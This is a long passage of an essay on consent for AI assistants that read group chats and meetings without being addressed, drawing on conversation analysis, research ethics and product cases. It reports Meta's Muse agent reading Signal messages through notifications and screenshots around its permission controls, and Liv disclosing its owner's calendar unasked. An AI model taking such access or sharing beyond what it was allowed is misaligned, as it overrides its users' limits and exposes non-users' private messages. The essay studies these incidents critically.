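# Consent for AI systems that read conversations they were not addressed in

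## What it means for an AI to read a conversation it was not addressed in

AI assistants now work inside group chats, work channels, forums and meetings. Many of them receive everything people write or say there, including what people address only to each other. Consent here means those people's agreement to the system reading their words and to whatever it does with them afterwards. People who study or record online groups were arguing about consent long before the assistants arrived.

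In a sales team's channel with eleven members, Ines writes a message that mentions only Tom. She tells him that the buyer at one of their customers is leaving in March, so he should hold the offer, and asks him to take Thursday's call because she has a hospital appointment. An assistant that the company has added to the channel also reads the message. It enters the buyer's departure in the customer's record, and in May it can bring up the departure or the appointment when somebody asks about that customer or about Ines.

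The case is invented, but companies sell similar software. In *Meet the new Slack*, Salesforce advertises an assistant that reads channels and updates deals and contacts on its own, so that a follow-up promised in a thread ends up in the customer records. Slack, Salesforce's work-chat service, advertises that its assistant "has been in the room all along".

### Who receives a message

Ines had some idea of her readers when she wrote. The sociologist Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, gave the classic account of what such an idea contains. He thought the words "speaker" and "hearer" were too crude because they don't distinguish following what somebody says from having an official place in the conversation. He called people with such a place ratified participants. They may not be listening, and somebody without a place may be following closely. The speaker usually turns to one ratified participant,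 the addressed recipient, while the others are unaddressed. Bystanders are people without an official place whose presence the participants can perceive. A bystander who catches some of the talk by accident is an overhearer, and one who secretly exploits the chance to listen is an eavesdropper, much like a person who listens in electronically.

Clark (1996), in *Using language*, organized this into a scheme with four characters. Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog. Barbara is the addressee, and Connie, who belongs to the conversation, is a side participant. Damon is nearby and can hear. He is a bystander if he is openly present and an eavesdropper if Alan does not know about him. Clark uses "overhearer" for both and adds that there are varieties in between. In the sales channel, Tom is the addressee and the nine other members are side participants.

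A speaker's duties to listeners depend on their roles. Alan has to make sure that Connie, too, understands what he is asking Barbara. He has no such duty to Damon, and can even disguise the question by asking about "you-know-what". He can only do this if he knows that Damon is there, so an eavesdropper hears the question undisguised. According to Goffman, bystanders have duties too. They should warn people who do not realise that others can hear them, show no interest, and draw back, to keep up "the fiction that they aren't present".

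An AI fits this scheme badly. It may be named in the member list, so it resembles a known bystander, but a polite bystander tries not to listen, and the AI reads every line. Its role can also differ between members. It is a bystander or even a participant to the colleague who installed it, but if Ines has never opened the member list, it is much like an eavesdropper to her, though nobody has hidden it from her.

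Goodwin, in *Interactive Footing* (2007), objected that Goffman offers a typology of participants but doesn't analyze how different kinds of participant build talk together as it goes along. The objection applies to AI assistants too. An assistant that has stayed silent for three weeks and then answers a question of Tom's has changed roles within a single turn. When it repeats Ines's remark in May to a manager who was never in the channel, it delivers her words to somebody who had no role in the conversation. Goffman's roles remain useful for asking whom a person was writing for, but they help less with what happens to the message later.

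### Kinds of AI reader

Four kinds of system come up again and again, and they differ in how they get to see messages.

| Kind of system | How messages reach it |
|---|---|
| Ambient AI | It receives the conversation continuously, including messages that nobody addressed to it |
| Addressed-only AI | It receives only the messages that mention or command it |
| Personal agent | It acts for one member and reads the conversation through that member's access |
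| Meeting note-taker | It joins the call or takes the recording afterwards, and turns the speech into a transcript and summary |

The kinds overlap. A note-taker that listens throughout a meeting is also an ambient AI, and so is a personal agent that receives every message in a chat.

*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys ambient agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. It contrasts "conversational agents", which a person talks to directly, with "overhearing agents", which listen to people talking to each other and offer suggestions or take actions in the background. Some overhearing agents are always active. Others start when a user presses a button or when a rule triggers them, such as one tied to calendar meetings. Commercial note-takers typically process a conversation after it ends.

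According to the survey, an agent that a user switches on in the middle of a spoken conversation has missed what came before, unless it keeps a rolling buffer of recent audio. With text it needs no buffer, because it can read the earlier messages. So an assistant in a group chat that wakes only when somebody mentions it may still read the hundred messages above the mention, and then it is not addressed-only in the sense of the table.

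An assistant that says nothing may still have read the conversation. *GroupGPT* (2026) describes a group-chat assistant in which a small language model monitors the whole message stream to decide whether the assistant should speak, so it reads the conversation even when the assistant stays silent. A second small model removes sensitive details from messages before any large model processes them, which is a real protection. In the workplace, de Boer's *Claude Tag Turns Slack Into an AI-Powered Company Brain* describes an ambient mode that brings up forgotten threads even when nobody has mentioned the assistant.

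Personal agents show the same gap between reading and speaking. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one agent's written instructions, which tell it to stay silent during casual banter in group chats where it receives every message, and not to treat access to its owner's things as permission to share them. These rules are sensible, but they limit what the agent says and passes on, not what it reads. A chat may also contain several such agents. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), whose first author added a personal agent called Liv to group chats, raises the possibility of a five-person chat in which three members have each brought their own.

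A person in Ines's position is a non-user, meaning the AI reads her words but she did not choose it or set it up. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, use the term a little more narrowly, for someone who is affected by the assistant but does not operate it. The wider sense suits questions of consent better. If Ines had asked the assistant something yesterday, she would be a user in their sense, but her message to Tom would still not be a request to the assistant.

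Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of assistants that developers built around a single user and that came to involve other people. They found five ways this happens. Three involve the others directly: people share an assistant, one person's assistant deals with somebody else, or separate users depend on the same underlying memory or infrastructure. The other two involve non-users indirectly, through information in a user's messages, mail and files, or through microphones and cameras. The review places note-takers in this last group. Of the 123 roles the review coded, 100 were direct and 23 indirect. As Chen and colleagues point out, these figures count what researchers have written about, not how often each thing happens. Researchers do seem to have given less attention to people who never use the assistant.

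### The researcher and the logger

Researchers and loggers read or kept conversations not addressed to them before AI systems did, and people who worry about AI readers tend to compare the AI with one or the other. A researcher reads a group's messages to learn something that holds beyond the group. A logger, which may be a person or a program, keeps a lasting record.

Logging matters because talk normally disappears. Clark notes that in face-to-face conversation the medium fades quickly and participants' actions leave no record, and that people proceed very differently when their speech is recorded. A work channel feels like talk, but it keeps a history that members know they can scroll through. An assistant that keeps a second copy therefore changes less in a channel than in a meeting, which would have no transcript without the assistant.

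Bruckman's *Ethical Guidelines for Research Online* (2002) allows a researcher to quote and analyse material without consent if it is in an official public archive that requires no password, no site policy forbids it, and the topic is not highly sensitive. Otherwise, the researcher typically needs consent from each individual they wish "to record, quote, or study in any way". Bruckman also asks researchers to consider whether recording talk that would otherwise disappear creates a risk for the people in it. She reports that people who announced in chatrooms that they were recording for research usually met with anger and were often thrown out. She concludes that a researcher who cannot ask for consent without disrupting the group must rethink the study or abandon it. She calls her guidelines a strict interpretation and expects many people to find looser standards acceptable.

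The assistant in the sales channel partly resembles both figures, because it keeps what Ines wrote and draws conclusions from it. It also works for the people it reads, which neither figure usually does, and Tom may be glad of that on Thursday.

### What makes consent valid

Consent here counts as valid when it is informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. Most of this standard comes from research ethics, above all the Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979. The report cites past abuses, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed the course of untreated syphilis in poor black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available.

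The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing the balance of benefit over harm. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission derived informed consent from respect for persons, the assessment of risks and benefits from beneficence, and the fair selection of subjects from justice. A group could therefore agree unanimously to an AI reader without considering beneficence or justice.

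The commission split the requirement that consent be informed into information and comprehension. People should learn the procedure, its purposes, the risks and benefits, and that they may ask questions and withdraw. The investigator must make sure they have understood. The commission also rejected the standard of telling people whatever practitioners usually tell them, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. That reasoning applies well to AI readers. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes group members who agreed to "an AI in the chat" while picturing the kind of chatbot they already knew, one whose memory, if it has any, belongs to the person talking to it. One respondent ingeniously tested whether Liv would leak gossip, something the person who brought Liv should have explained.

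Consent must be *voluntary*, so agreement does not count if it comes from threats or undue influence. The commission singles out pressure from people in authority, especially where they can impose sanctions. In a sales channel, the person who proposes adding the assistant may well be the manager who writes the other members' appraisals.

Consent must also be *specific*, because a person who agrees to one thing has not agreed to another. The commission does not list this requirement separately, but it follows from the duty to disclose the procedure and its purposes. For AI readers, the most important distinction is between agreeing that an AI is in the group and agreeing to what it does with the messages. People also distinguish between kinds of content. In interviews for *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), administrators of WhatsApp groups considered letting an AI see a group's content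 to draft its rules. They regarded the group's size and description as low-risk. One administrator could imagine handing over messages and links, but balked at members' private images and videos.

The Belmont list includes the freedom to withdraw at any time. Several of the WhatsApp administrators also thought that members themselves should give explicit consent and be able to take it back. Some AI systems have a memory store, a saved record from which they can later recall messages or conclusions drawn from them. When a person withdraws consent, such a system must stop reading their new messages, and something must also happen to what it has already saved.

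### Opt-in, opt-out and notice

Whoever installs an AI reader can approach the members in three ways. Under opt-in, the assistant uses a person's messages only after that person says yes, so it would skip Ines's message unless she had agreed. Under opt-out, it uses each person's messages until that person says no. Under notice, the installer tells people that the AI is reading but doesn't ask them for a decision. The practical difference between opt-in and opt-out is that people who never reply count as refusing under opt-in and as agreeing under opt-out.

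Designers often use the word consent for what is really notice. *Jarvis* (2026) presents a voice agent that listens to meetings, reads the document under discussion and can speak up, even to correct a participant. Its designers follow what they call the norm of AI note-takers, in which the agent announces itself and a person consents by joining the meeting. Under the definitions above, that is notice plus an inference of consent from the fact that people stayed. Anyone who wants the meeting without the agent can only stay away. Jarvis asks before it speaks, by raising a hand and letting the group admit the remark, but it does not ask before it listens. Zhu and Callison-Burch make a similar mistake when they recommend "clear consent mechanisms" to inform all parties of the recording.

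Zhu and Callison-Burch treat consent among several people as an open problem. They say most current systems either record only if every participant consents, or record by default on the assumption that people who object will keep away. They would like to see research on a middle option, in which a system leaves out the data of individuals who opt out and keeps working for the rest.

Chen and colleagues collected 118 instances of risk from 58 studies. Researchers had built or tested a response for 32 of them, had only proposed one for 70, and had offered nothing for 16. The tested measures that bear on consent mostly limit what a device captures. One crops camera images and asks the user to confirm before uploading them, and others record only the owner's voice or filter out people talking nearby. These measures may protect non-users quite well, but they don't ask them anything. Asking non-users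 in real time, or giving them a way to opt out, has so far only been proposed.

### The question

Does an AI system that reads a group's conversation without being addressed need the same consent from the members as a researcher studying the group or a logger recording it?

Anyone deciding on consent for a real channel should first establish what the system reads, what it keeps and whom it shares information with, because those facts determine whether it is more like a member, a logger or a researcher. They should then consider how private the members think the conversation is, which may have little to do with who can technically get in. The law also sets a minimum that the group cannot agree to lower. It makes sense to choose between opt-in, opt-out and notice only after settling these points, and then to decide whose agreement counts, taking into account people who join later and people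 who refuse.

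## Finding out what the system reads, keeps and passes on

Whoever installs an assistant like the one in Ines's channel needs to answer seven questions, and can usually do so from the platform's permission settings and the vendor's documentation:

- Which messages reach the system? Does it get all of them, or only those that mention it?
- Does the sender's name or account number come with each message?
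- What does the system store, and for how long?
- Can it recall what it stored in another channel, chat or meeting?
- Who can query it?
- May it act, for example by posting, sending or changing a record?
- Does the vendor use the messages to train models?

Knowing what a system reads tells you little about what it keeps or passes on. An assistant may read everything and store nothing, or it may read only the messages that mention it and keep those for years.

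### What the platform lets a bot receive

On most chat services, the platform decides which messages a bot can receive. Chou, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Bots can Snoop* (2024, later at USENIX Security 2025). On five services that officially support bots, they built a bot, added it to a group, sent ordinary messages, mentions and commands, and checked what the bot received.

| Service | Messages a bot receives | What it learns about the sender |
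|---|---|---|
| LINE | Everything | Identity |
| Telegram | By default ("privacy mode"), only system messages and messages that call it with a registered command; everything if privacy mode is off | Identity |
| Discord | By default, only messages that mention it or use its commands; everything if Discord approves the developer's request | Identity |
| Slack | Only messages that mention it, if it uses a newer permission made for that purpose; everything under the older permissions | Under the newer permission, an identifier that doesn't lead directly to a profile |
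| Keybase | Only messages that mention it or match its commands | Username |

Discord's review is manual and includes a check that the developer has a privacy policy. LINE normally offers groups end-to-end encryption, so that only the people in the chat can read the messages, not the company. When somebody adds a bot, LINE switches this off for the whole group, so the company can read even the messages the bot doesn't need. Members could easily miss this side effect of LINE's rule. Keybase keeps the encryption. Its members encrypt messages for the bot with a separate key, and the bot can detect that other messages exist but can't read them.

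WhatsApp, Viber and Signal had no official bots in group chats when Chou and colleagues looked. Developers instead ran automated accounts that posed as ordinary members and saw whatever a member sees. Platforms change their rules, so the table shows what to look up but may be out of date.

A bot often receives far more than it needs. Chou and colleagues examined one in a Discord group for people who program in the Go language. If somebody typed "?go" and a topic, the bot replied with a link to a tutorial. A public log from 2019 and 2020 contains 246,685 messages from the group. The bot received all of them, but only 580 (0.24%) began with that command. Its code also read each sender's ID and username, which it did not need in order to send a link. In one of the messages the bot had no use for, a user had accidentally pasted an email address along with an error log.

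This bot seems to have been harmless. Its code is public, and it dropped any message that didn't start with the command. In January 2022 its developers moved it to a newer kind of Discord command, which limits it to the messages meant for it. But group members would have had to read the code to know that it was dropping their messages, and most developers don't publish their bots' code.

A protective default also helps only if developers leave it on. Chou and colleagues looked at 1,577 bots in public Telegram chatrooms, using data from 2015 to 2019, and found that 718 of them (45.5%) had privacy mode switched off. Of those, 253 were in more than one group and three were in over a hundred. About 3.6% of users had encountered the same unrestricted bot in more than one group. Since Telegram passes on the sender's ID, the developer of such a bot could combine what one person wrote in several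 groups. The study didn't observe any developer doing this, though it cites an earlier experiment in which a bot's developer opened a link that researchers had posted in a group as bait. An installer is therefore safer checking the particular bot's setting than relying on the platform's default.

Chou and colleagues also designed a remedy, SnoopGuard. Before a message goes out, a small function on the sender's device checks whether it concerns the bot. If it doesn't, the bot never gets the key to read it. SnoopGuard can also hide the sender from the bot or replace the sender's name with a pseudonym. In a prototype with 50 users and 10 bots, sending a message took about 10 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

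This would work well for a bot with a narrow job, such as one that checks links for viruses and needs only messages that contain links. I doubt it would do much about an ambient AI.

 The job of an ambient AI is to notice whatever might matter, so the filter would have to let nearly everything through.

### An assistant in a work channel

Claude Tag, the Slack assistant whose ambient mode de Boer described, is a good case for working through the questions because its maker, Anthropic, has documented it in some detail. Anthropic released it in June 2026 as a preview for business customers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, and administrators choose which tools, information and channels it can use.

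After the app is installed, a member still has to invite Claude to a channel, or ask it to join a public one, according to Anthropic's *What the Claude Slack app can access*. Claude can then read the channel's full history, including messages posted before it arrived. Channels shared with another company are always off limits, and so are channels with guest accounts unless an administrator allows them.

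Within two months of the launch, Anthropic changed how Claude handles new messages. Until August, a small classifier looked at each message by itself and decided whether Claude should act on it. On 13 August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) announced that Claude itself now looks at all the messages, along with its memory and its standing instructions. In the announcement's example, an engineer named Priya has a theory about a bug, and another engineer, Devon, has evidence for it in a separate message. Neither is writing to Claude or asking for anything. The old classifier would have passed over both messages. Claude now reads them together, opens a thread, starts investigating and brings both engineers in. Anthropic says that Claude has become roughly 30% better at judging when to reply unprompted.

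Priya and Devon would probably be pleased, but their messages to the channel have become material for work that neither of them requested. The messages already reached a machine before August, but it only sorted them one by one, and a team that accepted Claude in June agreed to that sorting. Someone has to go through the questions again when a product changes like this.

By October, Anthropic had set Claude to stop reading a channel's main messages once about 100 of them had arrived since it last posted there. Claude starts reading them again when someone mentions it.

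### What it keeps

Ines's message is stored in two places, though she may think of it as a line in Slack that she can delete. Slack keeps one copy under the company's own retention settings. Anthropic keeps the other in a transcript that holds the messages Claude saw, the names of the people who sent them, and any attached files. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* describes what happens to this second copy when people try to delete it.

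| What somebody does | What happens on Anthropic's side |
|---|---|
| Ines edits her message | The transcript keeps both the old and the new text |
| Ines deletes a reply in a thread | The transcript keeps it, and Claude gets no notification |
| A member tells Claude to forget a note | Claude no longer reads the note, but earlier versions of the memory stay in storage |
| A member removes Claude from the channel | Transcripts and memory stay, and Claude picks them up again if somebody adds it back |
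| Ines leaves and the company closes her Slack account | Her messages stay in the channel's transcripts |
| Somebody deletes the whole channel | Anthropic deletes its transcripts and the channel's memory, but not notes that Claude had saved for the whole workspace |

An administrator, whom Anthropic calls an Owner, can also delete a channel's data without deleting the channel, or disconnect the whole workspace. Otherwise the data stay. During the public beta there was no automatic retention period, and a company's own retention setting for Claude didn't apply to these transcripts or to the memory. Letting the subscription lapse doesn't delete the data either. Anthropic warns that details may change before the general release, but under these rules an ordinary member could do little. If Ines deletes her line about the hospital appointment from Slack, her colleagues will stop seeing it, but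 the transcript will still have it with her name attached.

### Where a message can come up again

The next thing to establish is where the assistant can use what it has kept, since storage matters less if nobody can get at it. In December 2026, Anthropic described two sets of notes. Channel notes stay with the channel. Workspace notes can come from any public channel but not from private ones, and Claude reads them in every channel of the workspace, including private ones.

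If Ines's company used Claude Tag, where Claude could use a note about the buyer's departure would therefore depend on whether the sales channel is public. In a private channel, the note would stay in the channel's notes. In a public one, Claude could save it as a workspace note and use it to answer somebody in the finance team's channel. Anthropic intends workspace notes for things like company-wide conventions, and a buyer's plans don't look like one, but Claude itself decides whether to save them there. If an Owner later makes the channel private, workspace notes already made from it stay shared until somebody deletes them.

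Information can leave a channel by means other than notes. Claude can search public channels it doesn't belong to, as any Slack user can. On request, it will also read the transcripts of earlier sessions in a channel.

Anybody in the channel can ask Claude what it remembers, and can correct or remove entries. This safeguard lets Ines see what Claude has noted about her and have it changed, but any of the other ten members can ask too. Owners can open and edit the memory files, though Anthropic offers administrators no page or export that shows the individual messages people send to Claude.

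Claude's permissions also belong to the channel. Claude works through its own accounts, which an administrator connects, and everyone in the channel has the same access to them through Claude. A trainee in the sales channel could therefore have Claude look up anything the channel's connections reach, even if the trainee's own login wouldn't allow it. Claude can also post in other public channels it belongs to, with a line naming the channel where the request came from and the person who made it.

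OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in four countries on 13 November 2025, and the company extended it to most users a week later. Up to twenty people could join a chat by link, and ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to reply. It did not use its memories of individual members in the group or create new memories from what the group wrote. So ChatGPT read as widely as an ambient AI, but could not later bring up a remark from the group in a member's private chat.

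An AI system without memory can still leave a record of the conversation. ChatGPT's group chats were one of the few widely available products that combined broad reading with no memory. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that nobody could create or join a group chat from 9 July 2026, and that existing chats would become read-only, with their messages, files and images still available to the people in them. The company gave simplicity as its reason for ending the pilot, so the decision apparently had nothing to do with privacy.

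### Whether a quiet assistant still reads

Claude Tag may keep reading after someone tells it to be quiet, which is what people usually do when they find an assistant intrusive, and they may well suppose that it has stopped. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* described several commands for members. A member can tell Claude in a thread to answer only when somebody mentions it, and Claude then stops following the thread. A member can save the same instruction for the whole channel, but threads that Claude has already joined still forward their replies to it. A member can also remove Claude, after which it "can no longer read or post in that channel". Removal was the only channel-wide measure that the document said would end reading.

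The August update added a switch called "Respond automatically", which any member can turn off. Anthropic says that turning it off makes Claude speak only when somebody tags it, but doesn't promise that Claude stops reading other messages. Messages may stop reaching the model when the switch is off. An installer who can't get a clear answer should tell members that Claude is still reading.

Even a real pause doesn't prevent Claude from reading messages later. When somebody mentions Claude in a thread it hasn't been following, it receives some of the thread's earlier messages and can also read the channel's history. Speaking, reading and storing need separate controls, and a member who has used one has probably left the others unchanged.

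### Agents that read through one member's access

Platform permissions for bots don't cover a personal agent, which works on its owner's device or through its owner's account. SnoopGuard can't help either, because Chou and colleagues assume that no member cooperates with the bot. If one does, the bot can learn everything that member knows.

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that connects ChatGPT to Apple's Messages app on a Mac. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the plugin can search old texts, summarize group chats, draft replies and send them. The Mac's owner has to install it and grant several permissions, including access to the whole disk. The other people in the chats get no request or notification.

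OpenAI says the plugin works on the owner's Mac by default, opens Messages only when the owner asks for something in there, and builds no index of the messages. On any given day, then, it may read much less than Claude does in a busy channel. But to answer a single question, it can search years of conversation, including messages written when nobody in the conversation could have expected an AI to search them.

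Sataua's two experts disagreed about how bad this is. Walsh, a security and privacy specialist, compared the plugin to spyware because it lets a third party into the conversation without the other side ever finding out. Richardson, of the mobile security company Lookout, thought the word "a little too strong", since spyware works without the user's permission and this plugin is off until the user turns it on. Richardson seems to be thinking of the owner, who gave permission, and Walsh of the owner's friends, who did not. Whether one member may let an AI in on everyone's behalf depends on whose agreement counts, but it is already clear that every message the owner has kept reaches the system.

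Meta's agent Muse is a harder case, because even its owners could be wrong about what it read. Meta described careful controls when it launched Muse in September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system called Sentinel decides whether Muse may act on the internet or in a connected service, or must ask the user first. Users can allow reading without writing, and limit a permission to one task or a period of time.

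Two months later a Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), found that messages were reaching Muse by another route. It drew on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee had Muse on her personal phone, and it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted service that she had never connected to Muse. A colleague worked out that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to see push notifications, which often show the text of a message.

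Reuters then tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone, it took the text from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility settings that Apple provides for people with disabilities. In both cases it went around the Connector tool, where users choose the apps that Muse may use. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) notes that the same requests failed on an iPhone. Muse read the messages after the phone or laptop had decrypted them for their owner, without breaking Signal's encryption.

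Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can get into other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may be technically true of the employee, who had presumably tapped through the setup, but she didn't know that it covered her sister's messages, and her sister had granted nothing. Anyone trying to find out what a personal agent reads should therefore check the device's permissions as well as the list of connected apps.

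Apple responded that week by changing its operating system to give people more control over what agents can use. In *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*, Starks (2026) reported on 20 November that Signal would by default stop the AI features built into Apple's and Google's systems from taking screenshots of its messages. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) welcomed this as a useful new barrier. The block puts the decision with the messaging service, so a sender gets some protection without having to know what the recipient has installed. But blocking screenshots would not by itself stop AI systems from reading messages through notifications.

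Muse is also relevant to the question about training. Axios reports that, by default, Meta can train on the queries people make to one of its models, though account holders can turn this off. If an account holder asks Muse to summarize a group chat, the query may well include the other members' words, and those members can't opt out.

### Agreeing to its presence and agreeing to its processing

The case of Liv, the personal agent in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, shows how people can agree to an AI's presence without agreeing to let it process their messages. Leonardo Borges built Liv in early 2026 and gave it a name, a face and a phone number. It ran on Anthropic's Claude and kept its memory in files on Borges's private server. Borges added it to seven WhatsApp groups and two Signal groups, which had about fifteen to twenty members in total, and used it there for two months.

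When Borges asked, a friend in one group agreed to Liv being there. Later she posted a photo of her baby and was hurt that Liv didn't react, as if Liv were a rather cold member of the group. Nobody had explained to her that Liv had processed the picture and could save information from it in a memory that belonged to one member and that she could not inspect. Borges and his co-author, Asif Gill, argue that existing ways of asking for consent don't distinguish between an AI being present and an AI processing what people share.

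The study's own consent procedure had the same gap. Twelve of the friends had agreed to fill in a form about Liv. While revising the paper, Borges and Gill realised that this didn't clearly cover analysing the friends' chat messages, which came to about 16,000 with Borges's own. They then asked all thirteen people whose messages they were using for separate consent to use messages from Liv's time in the groups, messages from before it arrived, and particular quotations. All thirteen agreed. The mother also saw the passages about her, in her first language, and could have had them changed or taken out. An installer could ask about an assistant in much the same way, with one question for each use.

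The study is weak evidence, and it acknowledges this. Borges was the builder, the main subject and the only person who coded the material, and he sells a subscription service based on Liv. The "interviews" were written answers to an online form. The respondents were his friends and contacts, and they did not include people who had left the groups or refused to have Liv there, so objections may be more common than the study suggests. These limits do little to weaken the distinction, which rests on how the agent stores data. Borges was in a good position to know that, and one clear case is enough to show that a person can agree to one without knowing about the other. The study can't establish how often this happens, because its respondents were all people Borges knew.

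### When information turns up in the wrong setting

Liv also passed information on. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that Borges's day looked open except for a family call at 11 pm. Borges hadn't asked it to share his calendar. Nobody had attacked the system and nothing had malfunctioned; Liv was trying to help with the lunch plans. At other times it refused when friends fished for gossip about him. Its failure to hold back when a request looked innocent is worrying, because most requests in a group chat are innocent.

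Something a friend says in one group may also enter Liv's memory and come up in another group with different people. Liv pointed out to Borges that a note from their private messages could leak if a group session loaded the file containing it.

Some of the Muse reports are only weak evidence of leakage. Meta employees received bank balances, career advice and a message about childcare that had nothing to do with them, and they feared that Muse was mixing up accounts. Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model. Reuters couldn't establish whether they were hallucinations or came from other accounts. The reminder about the sister's message, however, is strong evidence that Muse had read something its owner thought was out of reach.

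Incidents like these show that information can travel, but not how often, and a rate for Liv or Muse would be a poor guide to a different product with different settings. An installer can learn more from a small test of the actual assistant, similar to what Reuters did with Muse. The installer can post a harmless invented fact in one channel, such as that a customer called Brandt is moving to Leeds, then ask the assistant about Brandt from another channel and from a colleague's account. The installer can ask again after deleting the message, and once more after removing the assistant and adding it back. The test should use several facts and run over several days, because an assistant like Claude decides for itself what to save, and may forget Brandt's move but remember a hospital appointment.

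## Deciding whether the AI is more like a member, a logger or a researcher

Once an installer knows what the assistant in Ines's channel reads, keeps and passes on, they can then compare it with readers that people already have rules for. Tom and the other members may read the channel and remember what they read without asking anyone. A logger who records the channel should at least tell the members, and a researcher who studies it usually has to ask each of them.

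These duties differ because the readers do different things with the messages. The table compares all three with an ambient AI that has a memory store, such as Claude Tag, on six features that affect how much someone like Ines can lose.

| Feature | Member | Logger | Researcher | Ambient AI with a memory store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting record | Memory, perhaps some notes | Complete | Whatever the study needs | Transcripts and saved notes |
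| Search | Others have to ask the member | Anyone who has the log | The research team | Anyone who may put a question to the assistant |
| Conclusions about individuals | Constantly, and mostly unspoken | None | Usually about the group, drawn from what individuals wrote | Yes, and it can save them |
| Use outside the group | Gossip, which manners restrain | Yes, if the logger publishes | Yes, in publications, often without names | Other channels, other systems, sometimes the vendor's training |
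| Whom the reading serves | The member and the group | The group, or whoever reads the log | Other researchers and the public | The employer or owner, and to some extent the members |
| Whether members can see and question the reader | Yes | They can read a published log | Only if the researcher has come forward | They can ask it what it remembers, but may not see all that it stores |

The AI doesn't fit any of the other three columns. It keeps about as much as a logger, and it can draw conclusions about people as a member does, except that it may write them down. Someone who wants to install it can use the table to argue that it is a teammate, and someone who objects can use the same table to argue that it is a recording device. It is more useful to compare the features one at a time, which is easier after looking at why people expect to be told about a logger but asked for permission by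 a researcher.

### Why a researcher has to ask

In the United States, researchers' duty to ask for consent comes mainly from the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services and 15 other departments and agencies jointly amended it in January 2017. The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates, but many universities apply similar standards to their other research.

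Whether a project falls under the rule depends on two definitions. In HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher gathers information by dealing with them directly, or about whom the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or if they gave it for a particular purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. In a study of the channel, Ines's line about the hospital would be private information.

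The 2017 amendment added the word "generates" to the rule, which had previously referred only to obtaining information. Under the current text, a researcher who infers from someone's messages that they are ill has a human subject, even if the person never mentioned an illness. The rule also requires the departments to reconsider at least every four years what counts as identifiable information, and to ask experts which analytic techniques can produce it.

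The definition of a human subject depends on whom the information is about, so it includes people who wrote none of the messages. In a study of the sales channel, the buyer who is leaving in March could be a human subject too.

A researcher covered by the rule must get informed consent unless the study is exempt or a review board waives the requirement. The board may grant a waiver if all of these conditions hold:

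- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning that the expected harm is no likelier or greater than in daily life or a routine examination.
- The researcher could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If the study uses identifiable private information, the researcher could not practicably do it with the identities removed.
- The waiver will not harm the rights and welfare of the people studied.
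- Where appropriate, the researcher will give them further information afterwards.

If researchers have asked someone for broad permission to store and reuse such information, and the person refused, the board can't waive consent for that use.

If the sales team had to apply for such a waiver for its assistant, the application would fail the second condition, because all eleven members are in one channel and somebody could ask them in an afternoon. It would probably fail the third too, since the assistant can update a customer's record without knowing which colleague supplied the news. A study of forum threads from fifteen years ago would have a much better case, because most of the people who posted in them can no longer be found.

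The team doesn't have to apply, because it wants to keep up with its customers, which has nothing to do with generalizable knowledge. UT Tyler's *Key Definitions*, a university's guide to the Common Rule, points out that each review board decides what "generalizable" means, but no sensible board would stretch it to cover a customer database. So a doctoral student with federal funding may need the agreement of all eleven people to analyse a month of their messages, while the company's software can read and act on the same messages for years without the Common Rule applying.

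A vendor can come closer to doing research than its customer does. Under the HHS definition, an activity can be research even if it is part of a program that isn't otherwise considered research, such as a service program. A vendor that studied its customers' channels to publish findings about how teams cooperate would be doing research in this sense, although the rule would bind the vendor only if a federal department were involved. Training a model on a group's messages is harder to classify. The company takes something general from the messages and uses it for people outside the group, which is a large part of what makes research different from ordinary reading.

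What the team owes Ines is still mostly an open question, even though the rule doesn't apply. The Belmont Report separates research from practice, such as a doctor's treatment of a patient. A doctor acts for the patient, whereas a researcher asks a person to bear a risk largely for other people's benefit. That difference seems to be the main reason research requires a separate and more careful kind of permission, and the same reason can apply to software that does no research.

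In Ines's case, it applies to some of what the assistant does and hardly at all to the rest. If the assistant reminds Tom on Thursday morning that he promised to take the call, it does what Ines wanted when she wrote the message. If it enters the buyer's departure in the customer's record, it serves the company, and Ines, who sells for the company, has little to complain about. But if it brings up the hospital appointment when a manager asks in May how reliable Ines is, it serves the manager to her detriment. She is then much like a research subject, but without a review board to protect her interests.

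### What the logger's norm assumes

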